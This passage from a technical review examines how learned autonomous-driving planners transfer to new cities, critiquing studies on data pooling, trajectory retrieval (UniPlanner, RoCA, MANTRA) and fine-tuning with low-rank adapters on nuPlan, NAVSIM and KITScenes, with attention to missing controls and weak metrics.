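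It also matters which data researchers add. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) began with 1,000 random ten-second clips, estimated how much adding clips from each nuPlan city would raise the driving score, and repeatedly added a clip from the city with the largest estimated gain.

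Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, then clips from Pittsburgh did. Las Vegas clips helped least, and adding more of them soon made little difference, probably because the random starting set already contained many. With 4,000 added clips, the method scored 84.3 on NAVSIM's extended score, compared with 80.4 for random selection. It matched random selection with 18% as many clips.

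This comparison holds the amount of data constant, but the method also ranks clips within each city, so the choice of cities doesn't account for the whole gain. The test scenes come from the same four cities, and the program favours data that raises the score there. The experiment shows how to cover known cities efficiently. Preparing a planner for an unknown city may require different data.

### The control a pooling claim needs

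To show that a second dataset helps a planner drive in new places, researchers need to train the same model with and without it and test both versions on a third dataset. Both versions need the same total number of examples and training steps, so that more data or longer training can't explain the difference. The test needs a third dataset because a planner has an advantage on any dataset it was trained on, and that dataset should come from cities that neither training dataset covers.

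| Study | Same model with and without the added data | Equal number of examples | Test on a dataset outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Base network only | No | No |
| Azevedo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jaiswal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dimlioglu and colleagues | Yes, with cities from one dataset | Yes | No |
| UniTraj (prediction only) | Yes | No | No |

No study in the table meets all three conditions. Among the planning studies, Azevedo and colleagues come closest, and they could meet all three by replacing some Waymo examples with NAVSIM examples instead of increasing the total number of examples.

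For object-level planners, researchers could train one design on 60,000 nuPlan scenes, on 60,000 Waymo scenes, and on 30,000 of each, then test all three versions in closed loop on the German drone recordings. The Waymo-only version is essential because, if the mixed version beat only the nuPlan version, Waymo's scenes might just be more useful or more like the German ones. If the mixed version beat both, the benefit would have to come from combining the datasets. Repeating each training run several times would show whether the difference is larger than chance variation between runs.

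## Reusing historical trajectories from other datasets

Datasets are hard to pool because their cameras, maps and labels differ, but nearly all of them record vehicles' positions over time. UniPlanner, which Yang and colleagues presented in October 2025, trains its main network on complete scenes from nuPlan. Two added modules use vehicle paths from Waymo and Lyft, without those datasets' maps, images or surrounding traffic.

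The method assumes that motion patterns are the same across datasets. According to Yang and colleagues, the same manoeuvres are about equally common in Waymo, Lyft and nuPlan, and similar past paths lead to similar future paths. If so, a planner in Boston can learn from how a car in San Francisco continued after slowing into a bend.

### How UniPlanner uses the borrowed paths

The borrowed data consists of about 3.2 million pairs, each with two seconds of a vehicle's past path and the eight seconds that followed. About 705,000 pairs come from Waymo and 2.5 million from Lyft.

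The first module, the mapper, trains on these pairs to predict the future path from the past one. It combines the outputs of two standard networks for processing sequences, an LSTM and a GRU. Yang and colleagues then remove the layers that output a path, freeze the rest and connect it to the main network, so training on nuPlan cannot change how the mapper summarizes the car's recent motion. They aim to keep the useful information in past motion while limiting shortcut learning.

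The program also hides parts of the mapper's summary while the main network trains, because freezing the mapper doesn't stop the main network from relying too heavily on that summary. To decide which parts to hide, it adds adjustable numbers to the summary, converts the result to values between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold of 0.7. The planner receives the whole summary when it drives. PlanTF hides inputs for the same reason, but chooses them at random.

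The second module searches a dictionary of 3,909 representative pairs for past paths similar to the car's own. It trains last, on nuPlan, with the rest of the planner frozen and nothing hidden.

### From one past path to nine possible futures

Suppose a car in a Waymo recording slows from 9.5 to 7.5 m/s over two seconds while following a left-hand bend. To file this pair, the program calculates five averages from the past path, divides each by a fixed bin width and rounds down:

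| Average over the two seconds | Value | Bin width | Bin number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | −1 m/s² | 2 | −1 |
| Speed | 8.5 m/s | 1 | 8 |
| Curvature | 0.03 per metre | 0.02 | 1 |
| Turning rate | 0.255 rad/s | 0.1 | 2 |
| Change in turning rate | 0.05 rad/s² | 0.1 | 0 |

Pairs with the same five bin numbers go into the same bin. Within each bin, a clustering algorithm separately sorts the past paths and the future paths into two groups each. The program keeps pairs near the centres of these groups and discards the rest.

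Now suppose the Waymo pair made it into the dictionary, and a car in a nuPlan simulation slows into a similar bend. The program compares the car's last two seconds with every past path in the dictionary:

score = 0.3 × similarity − 0.7 × distance

The similarity compares the features of the two past paths, and the distance measures how far apart the paths are. The program normalises both values. An entry with a similarity of 0.98 and a distance of 0.05 scores 0.259. One with a similarity of 0.99 and a distance of 0.20 scores 0.157, because distance has more weight.

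The program retrieves the futures of the nine highest-scoring entries. Some of these cars may have kept turning, while others straightened out or stopped. A small network encodes the nine futures in three groups of three, averages the results within each group, and keeps the largest value of each feature across the groups. The main network uses the resulting list of numbers to pick out relevant parts of the current scene. It therefore uses the nine futures as guidance without having to choose one.

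*GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an earlier planner that also retrieves human trajectories without a map. It sorts about 200,000 of them by the car's speed, acceleration and curvature at the start of each trajectory. UniPlanner's bins use averages over the preceding two seconds, so they can separate a car that has just begun to brake from one that has been braking for a while.

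UniPlanner's search does not use information about the road or traffic. It returns the same nine futures whether the light ahead is red or green, so the main network must determine which fit the scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) warns of a similar problem in planners that search by images and language, which can retrieve scenes with a similar meaning but the wrong road layout.

The binning also raises the share of turns from 17% of the original pairs to 55% of the dictionary, which should help with manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings. However, stationary cars have only seven entries. If that count refers to past motion, at least two of the futures retrieved for a car waiting at a light must come from cars that were already moving.

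### Results on nuPlan

Yang and colleagues tested UniPlanner on two selections of nuPlan scenes. Test14-random contains ordinary scenes from 14 scenario types, and Test14-hard contains difficult ones. The table gives closed-loop scores for every combination of the three additions.

| Additions to the baseline | Random, non-reactive | Random, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
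| None | 83.11 | 81.29 | 67.75 | 68.74 |
| Dictionary | 83.48 | 82.35 | 68.21 | 69.49 |
| Mapper | 84.42 | 83.40 | 68.15 | 69.48 |
| Masking | 84.19 | 81.74 | 67.54 | 69.79 |
| Dictionary and mapper | 85.41 | 83.60 | 68.01 | 69.87 |
| Dictionary and masking | 81.20 | 81.05 | 66.42 | 69.02 |
| Mapper and masking | 85.36 | 83.53 | 69.44 | 71.55 |
| All three | 87.25 | 85.25 | 71.38 | 70.99 |

The complete planner scored 2.25 to 4.14 points higher than the baseline. The paper reports these gains as percentages, but they are differences between scores. For example, the rise from 83.11 to 87.25 is 4.14 points, an increase of 5%.

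The dictionary and masking together lowered three of the four scores. Yang and colleagues explain that without the frozen mapper, the baseline has to learn to use past motion while part of it is hidden. Training the dictionary module then removes the mask and exposes what the baseline has learned badly. In reactive traffic on the hard scenes, adding the dictionary to the mapper and masking also lowered the score, from 71.55 to 70.99. Several of the differences in the table are under one point, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

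In three of the eight scenes that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the baseline stopped and never completed its turn, while UniPlanner completed it. The baseline's failure looks like the inertia problem, in which a planner keeps a stopped car stopped because it copies the car's recent lack of motion. The paper gives no sub-scores, so it is unclear whether better progress accounts for most of the gain across the full test sets.

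The next table compares UniPlanner with other planners. GameFormer models how road users respond to each other, and UniPlanner uses GameFormer's scene encoder and method of predicting traffic.

| Planner | Random, non-reactive | Random, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPlanner | 87.25 | 85.25 | 71.38 | 70.99 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.05 | 91.64 | 65.07 | 75.18 |
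| PlanTF | 86.40 | 80.59 | 72.68 | 61.70 |
| GameFormer | 80.33 | 81.75 | 64.68 | 65.70 |
| GameFormer with UniPlanner's additions | 81.90 | 81.40 | 65.84 | 67.85 |

The rule-based PDM-Closed scored higher than UniPlanner on three of the four measures. Part of its lead in reactive traffic may come from nuPlan's simplified reactive vehicles. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners benefit from these vehicles, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to more realistic traffic. This doesn't explain PDM-Closed's lead on the ordinary scenes in non-reactive traffic.

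UniPlanner's additions raised three of GameFormer's scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points and lowered the fourth by 0.35, although Yang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The comparison with plain IDM is unusable because the paper's IDM scores on the ordinary scenes are almost the same as PlanTF's, probably because of a copying error.

### Do vehicles move alike in every dataset?

To support their claim about motion patterns, Yang and colleagues sorted past paths into four manoeuvres by curvature and turning rate. They describe the resulting shares as remarkably consistent, but their own counts for Waymo and Lyft differ considerably:

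| Manoeuvre | Waymo | Lyft | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 19.6% | 24.2% | 0.2% |
| Forward | 46.2% | 63.6% | 45.1% |
| Left turn | 28.4% | 8.8% | 35.4% |
| Right turn | 5.9% | 3.4% | 19.3% |

Left turns are more than three times as common among the Waymo pairs as among the Lyft pairs. For the Waymo data to match Lyft's mix of manoeuvres, 22 of every 100 Waymo pairs would have to change category. Driving forward is the most common manoeuvre in both datasets, but that would be true of almost any collection of city driving.

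Some of the difference probably comes from the streets, since Lyft's data covers only one route. The Waymo figures are also odd, with nearly five left turns for every right turn. In right-hand traffic, left turns are wider and take longer, so they fill more two-second windows, but a ratio that high may also reflect how the researchers set the boundaries between categories.

Even a close match would be weak evidence, because the four categories omit most of what matters to a planner. A car driving slowly past a school and one travelling at 100 km/h both count as driving forward, as do a car following two seconds behind another and one following half a second behind. Drivers in two cities could differ in speed, following distance and willingness to give way, and still produce identical counts.

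The categories also don't distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic. A left turn is a wide arc across the oncoming lane in Boston but a tight turn around the near kerb in Singapore, and both fall into the same category. All the borrowed pairs come from the United States, so the dictionary has no examples from left-hand traffic for a planner in Singapore.

The second part of the claim concerns how past motion relates to future motion. There are 16 possible combinations of a past and a future manoeuvre, such as forward followed by a left turn. Yang and colleagues found that the same seven make up over 80% of cases in each dataset. Much of this share is expected, because these seven consist largely of the most common manoeuvres. Even if past and future manoeuvres were unrelated, the seven would cover about 68% of Waymo's cases and 63% of Lyft's, given the manoeuvre shares in the table.

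Cars also tend to continue their current motion, which raises the figure further in any dataset. This tendency is of little help to a planner, which must choose correctly when several futures are possible. The correct choice depends on the road, the traffic and the local rules.

Other research points to real differences between places. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found significant differences in behaviour between nuPlan's cities. Feng and colleagues' prediction models also lost accuracy when moved between those cities, even though they received past motion as input.

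A more demanding test would closely match cars' past paths across datasets and compare the paths that followed. For each group of matched cars, researchers could measure how far apart the future paths are within Waymo and between Waymo and nuPlan. If the distance between the datasets were no larger than the distance within Waymo, Waymo's future paths would predict nuPlan's as well as the claim implies. Matching the road layout as well would show whether differences come from the streets or the drivers.

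UniPlanner could still be useful even if its premise is false. The dictionary only needs to contain some futures that suit the new scene, and the main network needs to recognise them. The mix of manoeuvres doesn't need to be the same everywhere, because binning discards the original mix.

### Would nuPlan's own trajectories work as well?

Yang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to combining several datasets. But they don't report a version with the same modules built from nuPlan's trajectories alone, so the other datasets may not have contributed to the gain.

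Masking alone, which uses no outside data, raised the score on ordinary scenes in non-reactive traffic from 83.11 to 84.19. Adding the mapper and dictionary raised it by another three points. These modules also made the network larger, and training the dictionary module took another 50 passes through the nuPlan data. The larger network or the extra training might have raised the score whichever trajectories were used.

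There is good evidence that retrieval can work without data from other datasets. *RealDrive* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that searches its own training set for similar scenes, comparing the map and other road users. The planner produces a path by gradually removing noise from it. It relies heavily on the retrieved example in the early steps and on the current scene in the later ones. The table gives collision rates in open-loop tests, averaged over six planned paths per scene.

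| Dataset | No retrieval | Similar scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.43% | 0.26% | 4.01% |
| nuScenes | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

Retrieving similar scenes cut collisions by 40% on Waymo and 35% on nuScenes, although the planner had already trained on every scene it retrieved. Ding and colleagues found that retrieval helped most in rare situations. A dictionary of nuPlan's own trajectories might help UniPlanner in the same way.

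The results with random scenes show that a planner trained to use retrieved examples drives far worse when those examples are irrelevant. This is a risk for transfer because even the closest match in the database may be a poor one in an unfamiliar city.

The planner in *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) retrieves two recorded examples at every step as it drives closed-loop in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score was 4.6% higher than that of SimLingo, the planner it builds on. Fine-tuning without retrieval, a control for the extra training, did not reproduce the gain. The examples and the test both come from CARLA, so this is again retrieval from familiar surroundings.

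To test whether the Waymo and Lyft trajectories contribute anything, researchers could rebuild UniPlanner's mapper and dictionary from 3.2 million pairs in nuPlan's training set, keeping the bins, network sizes and training time the same. If the two versions scored equally well, the gain would come from the design. If the Waymo and Lyft version scored higher over several training runs, its trajectories would have added something that nuPlan's lacked. A third version that retrieves random entries would show whether UniPlanner depends on finding similar paths.

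Even if the foreign trajectories clearly improved performance, that would show only that they help on nuPlan. The main network trained on nuPlan and all the test scenes come from nuPlan, so Yang and colleagues haven't tested transfer to a new place. To do that, they would also have to test the versions on data outside nuPlan without further training. The German drone recordings would suit this test, since they come from cities that none of the three datasets covers. A harder test would be to train the main network without Singapore and then test it there, because the foreign trajectories also lack left-hand traffic.

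### Retrieval tested in other cities

A few models that use stored trajectories have been tested this way. *MANTRA* (Marchetti, Becattini and colleagues, 2020) forecasts trajectories using a memory of past and future paths, much like UniPlanner's dictionary. It adds a training example only if its existing memory would have led to a poor forecast, and it stored 190 of 8,613 examples from KITTI, a German dataset.

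The model adapts each retrieved future to the current vehicle's past path. With five forecasts per vehicle, the best one had an average error of 0.94 m over four seconds. A simpler version that copied the futures of the most similar past paths had an error of 1.75 m, even though it could search all 8,613 examples. This supports processing the retrieved futures, as UniPlanner does, instead of following one directly.

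Marchetti and colleagues then tested the model without retraining on Oxford RobotCar, recorded in Britain, where traffic drives on the left. Its best-of-five error was 1.03 m, compared with 1.50 m for INFER, an earlier model. On the KITTI split used for comparison with INFER, its error had been 0.90 m, so the move to Britain seems to have increased its error only slightly.

But the study includes no model trained on RobotCar, so we can't tell how much lower the error could have been. It also doesn't test simple extrapolation on RobotCar, even though a linear model had a lower error on that KITTI split (1.28 m) than the memory model's single most likely forecast (1.55 m). Like other forecasting tests, the RobotCar test gives little evidence of whether a planner could choose the correct lane.

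In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how well camera-based planners transfer between Boston and Singapore. They collected 7,168 human trajectories in 112 groups and learned a description of the kind of scene that goes with each trajectory. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new case from similar known examples, compares the current scene with these descriptions to predict a path. The method therefore uses what the cameras show as well as the car's motion.

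The table gives open-loop results on nuScenes, without any training on the target city, for SparseDrive-S and a small version of another planner, VAD.

| Planner | Transfer | Original: error, collisions | With RoCA: error, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Boston → Singapore | 1.25 m, 0.43% | 1.18 m, 0.21% |
| VAD | Singapore → Boston | 1.16 m, 0.22% | 1.01 m, 0.20% |
| SparseDrive-S | Boston → Singapore | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 0.79 m, 0.15% |
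| SparseDrive-S | Singapore → Boston | 1.01 m, 0.24% | 0.89 m, 0.16% |

RoCA reduced the error by 5% to 13%. VAD's collision rate in Singapore fell by half, a larger reduction but one based on few collisions. nuScenes has only about 6,000 validation cases across both cities, so a rate of 0.21% is at most about a dozen cases.

In these tests, the original planner learned from the stored trajectories as well as the human driver's path during training, but it didn't search the trajectories while driving. The results therefore show that this kind of training helps in a new city, but not whether retrieving trajectories there would help.

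It is also unclear whether the method helps with transfer in particular. On the ordinary nuScenes test, the same training reduced VAD's error by 16%, more than in either transfer, which suggests a generally better planner. It reduced SparseDrive-S's error by only 3% on that test, compared with about 13% in each transfer, which suggests a benefit specific to new cities.

### Memories of places

Some planners look up past drives by location instead of motion. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) uses this to test how much a NAVSIM score depends on current traffic. It replaces the camera input of the planner DrivoR with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features can contain the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the current vehicles or traffic light states.

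| Input, besides the car's own motion | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, a planner that used memories of past trajectories but no cameras performed nearly as well as one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues explain that the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that it is already braking, and that driving cautiously for four seconds avoids most collisions. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator with longer routes and more interaction, the planner without cameras did much worse.

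Most NAVSIM test scenes lie within metres of a training scene, so a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a retrieval method would work elsewhere. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), for example, presents a planner that retrieves 300 candidates from 110,335 trajectories in NAVSIM's training data. Although it searches by the intended motion, many of the stored trajectories probably come from the test streets.

A planner can do well in a city without having trained there, at least on this kind of test. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of the camera-based planner DrivoR, its extended score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Poh and colleagues' tests of two other planners suggested the opposite.

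Memories of places are only available where someone has already driven. *PriorEye* (2026) describes a similar system that stores street-level images from the whole area where the car will operate. A dictionary of motions can be used anywhere, but it has no information about the streets or local habits.

A database is easier to change than a trained network, so a company could replace borrowed trajectories with local ones as it collects them. Marchetti and colleagues gave their model new KITTI trajectories after training. It stored 16% of them, and its error on the remaining test examples fell without retraining. Srewa and colleagues made their planner drive more aggressively by changing its set of human demonstrations. Its average speed was 19.8% higher than with the conservative set. Neither study tested recordings from a new city.

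## Adapting a planner with data from the new place

Fine-tuning is a more common way to prepare a planner for a new city than adding local trajectories to a database the planner can look up. It continues training an existing model on a smaller set of new data. Fine-tuning greatly improved QCNet's forecasts in two South Korean cities. Fine-tuned planners also plan paths closer to those of local drivers, but they have often driven worse than before fine-tuning in the few closed-loop tests.

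### Forgetting and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting, a loss of performance on the source data. Training on the new data alone doesn't penalize mistakes in the old cities, so it can overwrite what the planner learned there. Forgetting is avoidable unless the cities' rules conflict and the input doesn't show which city the planner is in. A common remedy is replay, which mixes scenes from the source data into the new training set.

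A low-rank adapter limits how much fine-tuning can change a planner. Each layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. The adapter adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices, A and B:

output = W × x + B × A × x

A reduces the input to a few values, and B expands them to the size of the output. The rank is the number of these values. Training starts with the correction at zero, so the planner initially drives exactly as before.

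Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, used adapters on a learned planner. One of the planner's layers turns 256 numbers into 1,024, so its W has 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 weights. At rank 4, A has 4 × 256 = 1,024 weights and B has 1,024 × 4 = 4,096, for a total of 5,120, or 2% of W. The rank-4 adapter for the whole planner has 78,368 weights, compared with the planner's 14.5 million. The low rank also limits the adapter, because its correction in each layer can depend on only four combinations of the inputs.

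If W stays frozen, removing the adapter restores the original planner, so a company could keep one adapter for each city and switch between them. Removing the adapter doesn't undo the fine-tuning if training also changes W.

### From Boston and Pittsburgh to Singapore

Diehl and colleagues tested fine-tuning in closed loop, in both the original cities and the new one. They used DTPP, a planner that proposes paths along the lanes, predicts how other road users will move and picks the path with the lowest cost under a learned formula. They trained it on about 155,000 samples from nuPlan's Boston and Pittsburgh recordings, then fine-tuned it on about 33,000 from Singapore.

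Fine-tuning made the planner better at predicting the human path in Singapore, reducing its average distance from that path from 3.32 to 2.53 m. But the planner drove worse there in closed loop with non-reactive traffic, where its score fell from 0.740 to 0.667 out of 1.

Diehl and colleagues suspect that the planner learned from Singapore's emptier scenes to copy its own past motion and give too little weight to traffic. In one scene, the fine-tuned planner misjudged a slow vehicle ahead and rear-ended it.

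To counter this, they added rewards during training for making progress and avoiding collisions, and randomly hid the car's past motion, much as PlanTF does. They also added a low-rank layer called LoRD (low-rank residual decoder), which corrects the predicted movements of other road users before the planner calculates its costs. LoRD adds only 0.09% more parameters, but they still train all the planner's other weights too.

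The table gives the results. The home scores (Boston and Pittsburgh) are calculated from the published Singapore scores and the averages over both sets of cities.

| Version | Error in Singapore | Singapore: non-reactive, reactive | Home: non-reactive, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.32 m | 0.740, 0.705 | 0.776, 0.731 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.53 m | 0.667, 0.695 | 0.555, 0.643 |
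| With LoRD | 2.42 m | 0.655, 0.678 | 0.557, 0.688 |
| With LoRD and replay | 2.37 m | 0.708, 0.695 | 0.718, 0.615 |
| With rewards and hidden history | 2.54 m | 0.703, 0.702 | 0.701, 0.586 |
| With LoRD, rewards and hidden history | 2.54 m | 0.759, 0.764 | 0.697, 0.626 |

LoRD alone lowered both Singapore scores slightly compared with plain fine-tuning. It helped only when combined with the rewards and hidden history, and that combination had the best Singapore scores. The combination's path error was almost the same as plain fine-tuning's, so the difference would not have shown up in the open-loop test.

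The 9.93% closed-loop gain in the paper's abstract is measured against plain fine-tuning, which had made the planner worse. It is the rise from 0.695 to 0.764 in reactive traffic, although the introduction labels it non-reactive. Compared with the planner before any fine-tuning, the full method gained 8.4% in reactive traffic and only 2.6% in non-reactive traffic.

Each of these scores comes from 80 scenarios. Moving one scenario between zero and a perfect score changes the average by 0.0125, so one or two scenarios could account for the 2.6% gain, and about six for the loss from plain fine-tuning. Diehl and colleagues don't report how much the nuPlan scores vary across repeated training runs. They also didn't train the original planner with the rewards and hidden history. Doing so might have raised its Singapore score without any Singapore data.

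Every fine-tuned version scored lower than the original planner on the original dataset. Replay recovered most of this loss in non-reactive traffic but none of it in reactive traffic, where even the full method scored below plain fine-tuning.

Replay worked better in the same paper's forecasting test on German motorways, which moved the models to a stretch of road they had not trained on. Fine-tuning alone raised the final error on the original roads from 1.95 to 2.90 m. Adding replay limited it to 2.22 m, and adding both replay and LoRD kept it at 1.95 m. Neither addition harmed the forecasts on the new road.

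Diehl and colleagues also fine-tuned a simpler planner that outputs a path directly. In Singapore, its paths were closer to the human drivers' paths than DTPP's were (1.47 m against 2.53 m), but it scored only 0.19 in closed loop, compared with 0.67 for DTPP. DTPP's candidate paths follow the lanes, which makes it much harder for the car to leave the road.

### Choosing an old adapter or training on new scenes

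A company with adapters for several places might pick the most suitable one for a new place instead of training again. Li and colleagues tested this with a version of Diffusion Planner that has one shared adapter and four regional ones, trained for two university campuses, a suburb and a test site. The new places were a research campus, a suburban district and an open park in Japan's Aichi Prefecture.

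Lateral offset is the farthest that an eight-second plan strays sideways from the direction of the car's starting lane. The Nagoya adapter, the nearest geographically, had an average offset of 13.7 m. None of eight automatic ways of choosing or weighting the adapters did better on average. Even choosing the best of the four adapters for each scene in hindsight would have reduced the offset by only 0.9 m, so better selection could not have helped much.

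Further training reduced the offset far more. Li and colleagues took 20 scenes from the suburban district, added 200 from the original areas as replay, and trained all the adapters for 500 steps, which took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. They trained the planner to maximise a reward calculated from the map and route, so they needed no recordings of people driving in the district. On separate test scenes, the offset was 6.9 m, compared with 12.4 m for the Nagoya adapter. When they used only five new scenes, the results varied widely between training runs.

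Replay mattered more for the old areas than for the new ones. The planner with the lowest offset in the new places, 4.0 m, was trained without replay but with a penalty for moving its weights far from their starting values. However, its offsets in the four original areas rose by a combined 37.8 m, compared with 0.9 m with replay. These results fit the idea that forgetting is avoidable when one planner can do well in both sets of places.

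Li and colleagues also trained the shared adapter on altered scenes from the original areas, with lanes rotated by up to 45 degrees, bent or missing a boundary. In the park, whose layout differs most from the training areas, this version combined with the Kashiwa adapter had an offset of 11.1 m, compared with 31.9 m for the Nagoya adapter. It required no data from the new places but did worse than the Nagoya adapter on the other two maps.

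Lateral offset is a poor measure of driving. A correct turn at a junction increases it, and a stationary car has an offset of zero. One method that Li and colleagues rejected reduced the offset to 5.7 metres by producing plans that covered only 12 metres in eight seconds. The plans from the replay version covered 187 metres in the same time, an average of 84 km/h, which is implausibly fast for a campus, a suburb or a park. The new scenes also contain no other road users, so the test could not detect collisions.

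### Leaving one city out of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on nuPlan. They fine-tuned a rank-4 adapter on three of the dataset's cities and tested the planner in the fourth. When they left out Singapore, the offset there fell from 8.64 to 5.60 m, even though Singapore drives on the left and the other three cities drive on the right.

This is weak evidence of transfer to a new city. Only the fine-tuning left Singapore out, and the planner being fine-tuned was an existing nuPlan model. Versions fine-tuned with Singapore data had offsets of 5.10 to 5.61 m there, so leaving the city out made little difference. Fine-tuning seems to have reduced sideways movement everywhere, regardless of which cities the data came from.

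In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, the fine-tuned planners scored lower than the original planner in all four left-out cities, and significantly lower in three. In Singapore, the score fell from 0.858 to 0.598. The drivable-area sub-score there fell from 0.97 to 0.76, meaning the fine-tuned planner left the road more often, even though its lateral offset had been 35% better.

These results complicate Diehl and colleagues' explanation for their loss. Singapore's empty scenes cannot have caused the drop here, because the fine-tuning used no Singapore data. Copying past motion is also a less likely cause, because Zheng, Liang and colleagues designed Diffusion Planner without the car's own speed or acceleration as inputs (*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, 2025). Perhaps fine-tuning on recorded paths harms closed-loop driving more generally, for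 example by disturbing how a planner recovers from small errors. A useful control would be to continue training DTPP on 33,000 more samples from Boston and Pittsburgh. If its closed-loop score fell by as much, Singapore's traffic would not be the cause.

### Runs on a real vehicle in Kashiwa

Li and colleagues also report two runs with a small electric vehicle on a course in Kashiwa, one of the original training areas. The vehicle used the shared and Kashiwa adapters from an earlier round of reward-based training. It completed the course in the first run. By an automatic measure of jerks and sudden speed changes, 47.7% of the scored moments were uncomfortable, compared with 37.7% for a human driver.

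In the second run, on the same day with the same adapters, the vehicle moved 72 metres at no more than 0.23 m/s, then stopped and did not start again. It had no comfort violations because it barely moved. The adapters fine-tuned with replay have not yet run on a vehicle, so neither run tests adaptation to a new place.

In simulations on Kashiwa scenes, the reward-trained adapter had the side effect of raising the share of uncomfortable plans from 0.8% to 81.4%. Most of the increase came from the part of the adapter on the layer that first processes the noisy path the planner refines. Switching off that part alone reduced the share to 7.4%.

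The adapter also made the planner worse around traffic. When Li and colleagues inserted a car cutting in ahead, 39.8% of the adapted planner's plans led to a collision, compared with 17.0% without the adapter. None of the 400 Kashiwa scenes they sampled contained another active road user, so the adapter was probably trained on few examples of avoiding one.

### From nuPlan to German streets

*AutoE2E* (Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group, 2026) adapted a camera-based planner, released in November 2026, to a dataset that differed more from its training data. It trained the planner on nuPlan, then fine-tuned it on about 39,000 samples from 364 scenes of KITScenes, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen with different cameras. The image-processing part of the network stayed frozen, and only 1.8% of the planner's 79.9 million parameters could change.

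On 117 separate KITScenes scenes, fine-tuning reduced the planner's average distance from the human path over five seconds by 15%, from 2.30 to 1.94 m. The planner had transferred fairly well even before fine-tuning. On a smaller selection of those scenes, its average error over three seconds was 0.85 m after training on nuPlan and 0.74 m after fine-tuning, compared with 1.16 m for a formula that assumes constant velocity.

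The planner also receives a map and a route. The route may have made the task easier, because the working group derived it afterwards from the lanes the human driver had used and marked the driver's final position at its end. On a different set of German scenes without maps or routes, fine-tuning made almost no difference. The average error over five seconds fell from 2.11 to 2.10 m, and the error over three seconds rose from 0.79 to 0.83 m. Fine-tuning may have taught the planner more about using German maps and routes than about interpreting German streets, but the two sets of scenes differ too much to establish this.

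The fine-tuned version has no closed-loop results, but the working group tested the nuPlan version in five scenes of AlpaSim, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. The planner hit nothing, but it left the road in four of the five scenes within about four seconds of taking over. It did so because it kept copying its own recent turning motion. When the researchers replayed the inputs with the motion history set to zero, the planned path stayed within about two degrees of straight, even where the car had already drifted out of line.

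This is direct evidence of the copying that Diehl and colleagues suspected in DTPP, but the copying appeared before the planner had trained on any data from the new place. Fine-tuning on recorded paths alone probably would not remove it, because copying past motion also fits German recordings. The working group plans to hide or shorten the history during training.

### Adapting with images alone

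Fine-tuning normally needs the path that a human driver took in each new scene. RoCA, a method by Yasarla and colleagues that uses stored trajectories, can also fine-tune a planner with images alone. Its Gaussian process predicts a path for each new scene and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. RoCA then trains the planner to match the predicted paths, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones.

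The table gives the average distance from the human path in open-loop tests on nuScenes.

| Planner | Transfer | No adaptation | Plain fine-tuning | RoCA, images only | RoCA, images and human paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Boston → Singapore | 1.25 m | 1.19 m | 1.03 m | 0.95 m |
| VAD | Singapore → Boston | 1.16 m | 1.11 m | 0.95 m | 0.89 m |
| SparseDrive-S | Boston → Singapore | 0.90 m | 0.54 m | 0.71 m | 0.49 m |
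| SparseDrive-S | Singapore → Boston | 1.01 m | 0.67 m | 0.69 m | 0.51 m |

RoCA had the lowest error in every case when human paths were available. With images alone, it beat plain fine-tuning for VAD but not for SparseDrive-S. Planners trained with RoCA already transferred better before adaptation, which explains part of its advantage. When SparseDrive-S was adapted from Boston to Singapore with human paths, its error fell by 38% with RoCA and by 40% without it, so RoCA's lower final error there came from its lower starting error.

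A planner can be adapted with little local data. Yasarla and colleagues adapted SparseDrive-S to Singapore with 15% of that city's training samples, chosen where RoCA was most uncertain, and reached an error of 0.56 m, compared with 0.54 m for plain fine-tuning on all the samples. With 5%, RoCA reached 0.67 m using the most uncertain samples and 0.71 m using random ones, so the training method contributed more than the selection did. Choosing samples this way saves the work of preparing human paths, but someone still has to drive around the city and record the images first.

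Yasarla and colleagues did not test the adapted planners in their original city, so the amount of forgetting is unknown. All their tests were open-loop. DTPP's path error also fell by 24% after fine-tuning in Singapore, but the planner drove worse.

### Retraining a design on new data

Some results described as transfer concern a planner's design rather than a trained planner. Zheng and colleagues collected 200 hours of city driving by delivery vehicles, converted it to a nuPlan-compatible format, and trained Diffusion Planner on the delivery data. They report that it has "robust transferability in diverse driving styles". The experiment shows that the same network can learn another kind of driving when it has enough examples, but it didn't test whether a planner trained on nuPlan can drive a delivery vehicle. The nuPlan-trained version lost more than half its score on the German and San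 Francisco drone scenes.

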